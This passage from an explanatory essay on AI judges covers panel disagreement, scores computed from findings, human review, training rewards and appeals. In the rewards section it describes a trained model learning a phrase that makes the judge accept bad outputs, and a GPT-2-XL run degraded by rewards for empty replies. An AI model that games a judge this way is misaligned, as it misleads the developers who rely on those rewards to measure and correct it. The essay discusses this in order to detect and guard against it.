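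Some of the verdicts counted as shared mistakes may be correct or reasonable. Mikhailov and colleagues had one person label each comparison, so when five good judges all disagree with a label, the label may be wrong. Kohli's labels are much stronger, but people disagreed a lot on a third of the sentence pairs, and several models could share a reasonable minority reading of those. The panel consisted of older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The overlap may be smaller for newer judges on questions with one clear answer, but a developer would have to measure it.

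Disagreement within a panel is still useful for choosing which verdicts humans should review. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. If perfect human reviewers checked every split verdict, they would correct about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but they would have to read 68% of the pairs. Reading the same number of pairs at random would correct about 68% of the mistakes.

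A panel may be more useful for the faults it finds than for its votes. If four judges accept a program and a fifth names an input that should crash it, a programmer can run the program on that input. If it crashes, the program is faulty, even though four judges accepted it. All the judges could still miss the same fault.

### Calculating the verdict from the findings

A judge sometimes identifies a student's key error but still gives too high a score, as in two worked examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests AI judges on students' mathematics.

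*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an AI auditor of research. The auditor read 23 packages of claims, experiments, code and failed attempts, and scored each from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The researchers had added to each package a claim in favor of an approach that its own records listed as a dead end. The auditor found all 23 added claims and marked 22 as critical faults. For those 22, the scoring guide called for a 1 or a 2 on the relevant quality, but the auditor gave a 3 or a 4.

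Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores should come from the list of findings instead of a separate judgment. A program can compute the scores with a simple rule. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), a judge's total is the sum of three scores, each from 1 to 3, but it drops to 0 if the judge flags a critical issue such as invented evidence. For rubrics, a program could apply the rule from the consistency check in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* directly to the findings. That check treats a failing verdict on a criterion as justified if the explanation identifies one missing part, and a passing verdict as justified only if the explanation supports every required part.

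A calculated verdict can't contradict its reasons, and if someone shows that a finding is false, the program can delete it and recalculate. But until a false finding is deleted, it counts in full. Under the rule in *The Confident Liar*, one invented critical issue lowers a response's score from 9 to 0.

Faults that the judge fails to list don't affect the score. Liu and colleagues also added to each package an experiment that supported no claim, and the auditor noticed only 5 of the 23. It worked from the claims to the experiments, so it never looked for experiments that no claim used. A program that calculated the score would have missed the other 18 too. The test counted only the planted faults, so it doesn't show how many false findings the auditor made.

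The earlier example with 500 valid and 500 invalid proofs shows the tradeoff. Suppose a perfect checker deletes GPT-5.5's false faults and a program then accepts every proof with no faults left:

| Mistake | GPT-5.5's own verdicts | Calculated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 105.5 | 0 |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 133.5 | 224.5 |
| Total | 239 | 224.5 |

The total hardly changes, because GPT-5.5 had correctly rejected 91 invalid proofs but cited faults that didn't exist, and those proofs now pass. This may suit a benchmark or an exam, where wrongful rejections are the main worry. A safety check should hold these outputs for another look instead of passing them.

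### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human review costs much more than another run of a judge. Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each comparison took about 12 minutes, so one comparison cost about $5 in pay alone. *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests AI systems that support caregivers, puts the cost of a full evaluation by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3 to 10 cents. The tasks differ, but a person probably costs at least 50 times as much, and an expert who can check a graduate-level proof would cost even more.

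A developer therefore has to choose which cases people review. In the GPT-5.5 example, the reason fails for about 197 of the rejected proofs. If experts read all of those rejections, 54% of their reviews would find a valid proof. If they read accepted proofs instead, 25% of their reviews would find an invalid one. The experts should start with the rejections if both mistakes are equally harmful, and with the accepted proofs if accepting an invalid proof is more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a valid one, even though nothing about the accepted proofs looks suspicious.

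Other signals can also pick out cases for review. *InvisibleBench* runs its judge five times on safety questions and flags cases for human review when the runs disagree. This takes little effort, but it misses any mistake the judge makes every time. A confidence score can also help if the developer has checked that it still predicts mistakes after a reason has failed.

Liu and colleagues propose that people step in when a paper's authors contest an AI reviewer's findings. Authors know their own work well, so they should be good at spotting invented faults. But they have no reason to contest a favorable review that missed a real fault. A developer who relies on appeals should also have people read a random sample of the outputs the judge accepted. These readers should form their own view before seeing the judge's verdict.

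### Rewards for training another model

Judges that supply training rewards can make many mistakes without doing much harm, as long as the mistakes have no pattern. If the reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, the average reward is TPR for good outputs and 1 − TNR for bad ones. The difference is TPR + TNR − 1, which also appears in the correction for averages. With GPT-5.5's rates it is 0.52, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. If the chance of acceptance depended only on whether an output was good or bad, training would still favor good outputs, with about half the signal.

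Real judges' mistakes follow patterns, which a model can learn to exploit during training. Suppose 1% of bad outputs contain a phrase that always makes the judge accept them, and the judge rejects 73% of the other bad outputs. The phrase lowers the TNR by less than a percentage point, so a test before training would probably miss it. If the model then learns to use the phrase in half of its bad outputs, the TNR falls to about 37%. The error rates the developer measured before training no longer apply, because the judge's rewards have changed what the model writes.

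Liu and colleagues describe a case where this happened when AI agents had to train GPT-2-XL, an old language model, to chat. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, a small Llama model picked the winner, and GPT-2-XL trained on the winning replies. Sometimes the judge picked a reply that was empty or contained only punctuation, and training on those replies taught the model to write more of them. The trained model's win rate against two reference chatbots fell from about 62% to 13% in one run and to 44% in another. The suggested fix was to discard any winner with fewer than three letters.

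A filter like this works only against a flaw somebody has noticed, and the judge's stated reasons may not help anyone notice it. If a judge's reasons praise accuracy but its verdicts favor length, a developer who reads the reasons will expect more accurate answers and get longer ones. Meta-verification can remove the false praise from the rationales without changing what affects the verdicts. The cue tests described earlier are more useful here. The developer should repeat them on fresh outputs during training, and compare the judge's verdicts with those of a second judge or human reviewers whose verdicts are never used as rewards.

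### Advice and decisions that people can appeal

When a judge gives advice, most of the value to the reader is in the reason. A programmer who learns only that the code is wrong still has to find the bug, and a wrong explanation may lead them to break code that worked, even if the verdict is correct. Even a true reason can be unhelpful, as in the public housing example, so it is more useful to check whether acting on the advice solves the problem.

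On appeal, the question is instead whether a decision should stand once its reasons have failed. US law treats courts and government agencies differently here. An appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment if the result was right but the reason was wrong, because sending the case back would often just produce the same result with a better explanation.

Courts usually uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, a rule that comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, saying that earlier court decisions forbade it. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid it. The Court refused to supply a better reason because Congress had left such judgments to the agency, not the courts. The agency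 then issued the same order with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

When an AI judge gives a wrong reason for its verdict, the person hearing the appeal should uphold the verdict for a different reason only if they can settle the question directly. If the judge rejects a program for a bug that doesn't exist and the reviewer finds a real one, the rejection can stand, as long as the program's author learns the real reason. But if the judge had to weigh an applicant's strengths against their weaknesses, someone should make the decision again. A reviewer who upholds it for a better reason is defending a decision that nobody made on that ground, and the applicant never had a chance to answer that reason.

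The applicant's second hearing shouldn't go to the same judge with its first verdict in view, since it could return the same verdict with a new justification. Justice Jackson, dissenting in 1947, objected that the Court was upholding the same order it had earlier held invalid. A person or a different model that hasn't seen the first verdict would give the applicant a fairer hearing.

### Tolerances and checks

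The table sets out how far each use can tolerate wrong reasons and what a developer should check before relying on the verdicts.

| Use | Tolerance for wrong reasons | Required check |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one model | High, if the judge's error rates are known | Measure TPR and TNR on labeled outputs from that model, then apply the correction |
| Comparison of models | High, if the error rates are known for each model | Measure the rates separately for each model, and weaken the claim if they are poor or differ |
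| Rejecting one output | High if another real and sufficient fault remains, low if none does | Check the stated faults, and get a new judgment if none holds |
| Accepting one output | Low, because a faulty check leaves part of the output unexamined | Redo the faulty check, and test a sample of accepted outputs by other means |
| Verdict calculated from findings | Very low, because one false finding can change the verdict | Check every finding that could change the verdict, and search separately for missed faults |
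| Training reward | Low, because a wrong reason can hide what the judge rewards | Alter outputs without changing their quality, retest during training, and keep a separate judge or human reviewers out of the reward |
| Advice | None for the reasons people act on | Try the suggested change and see whether it works |
| Decision open to appeal | None for the reasons the decision depends on | Let the person affected contest the reasons, and decide again without showing the first verdict if they fail |
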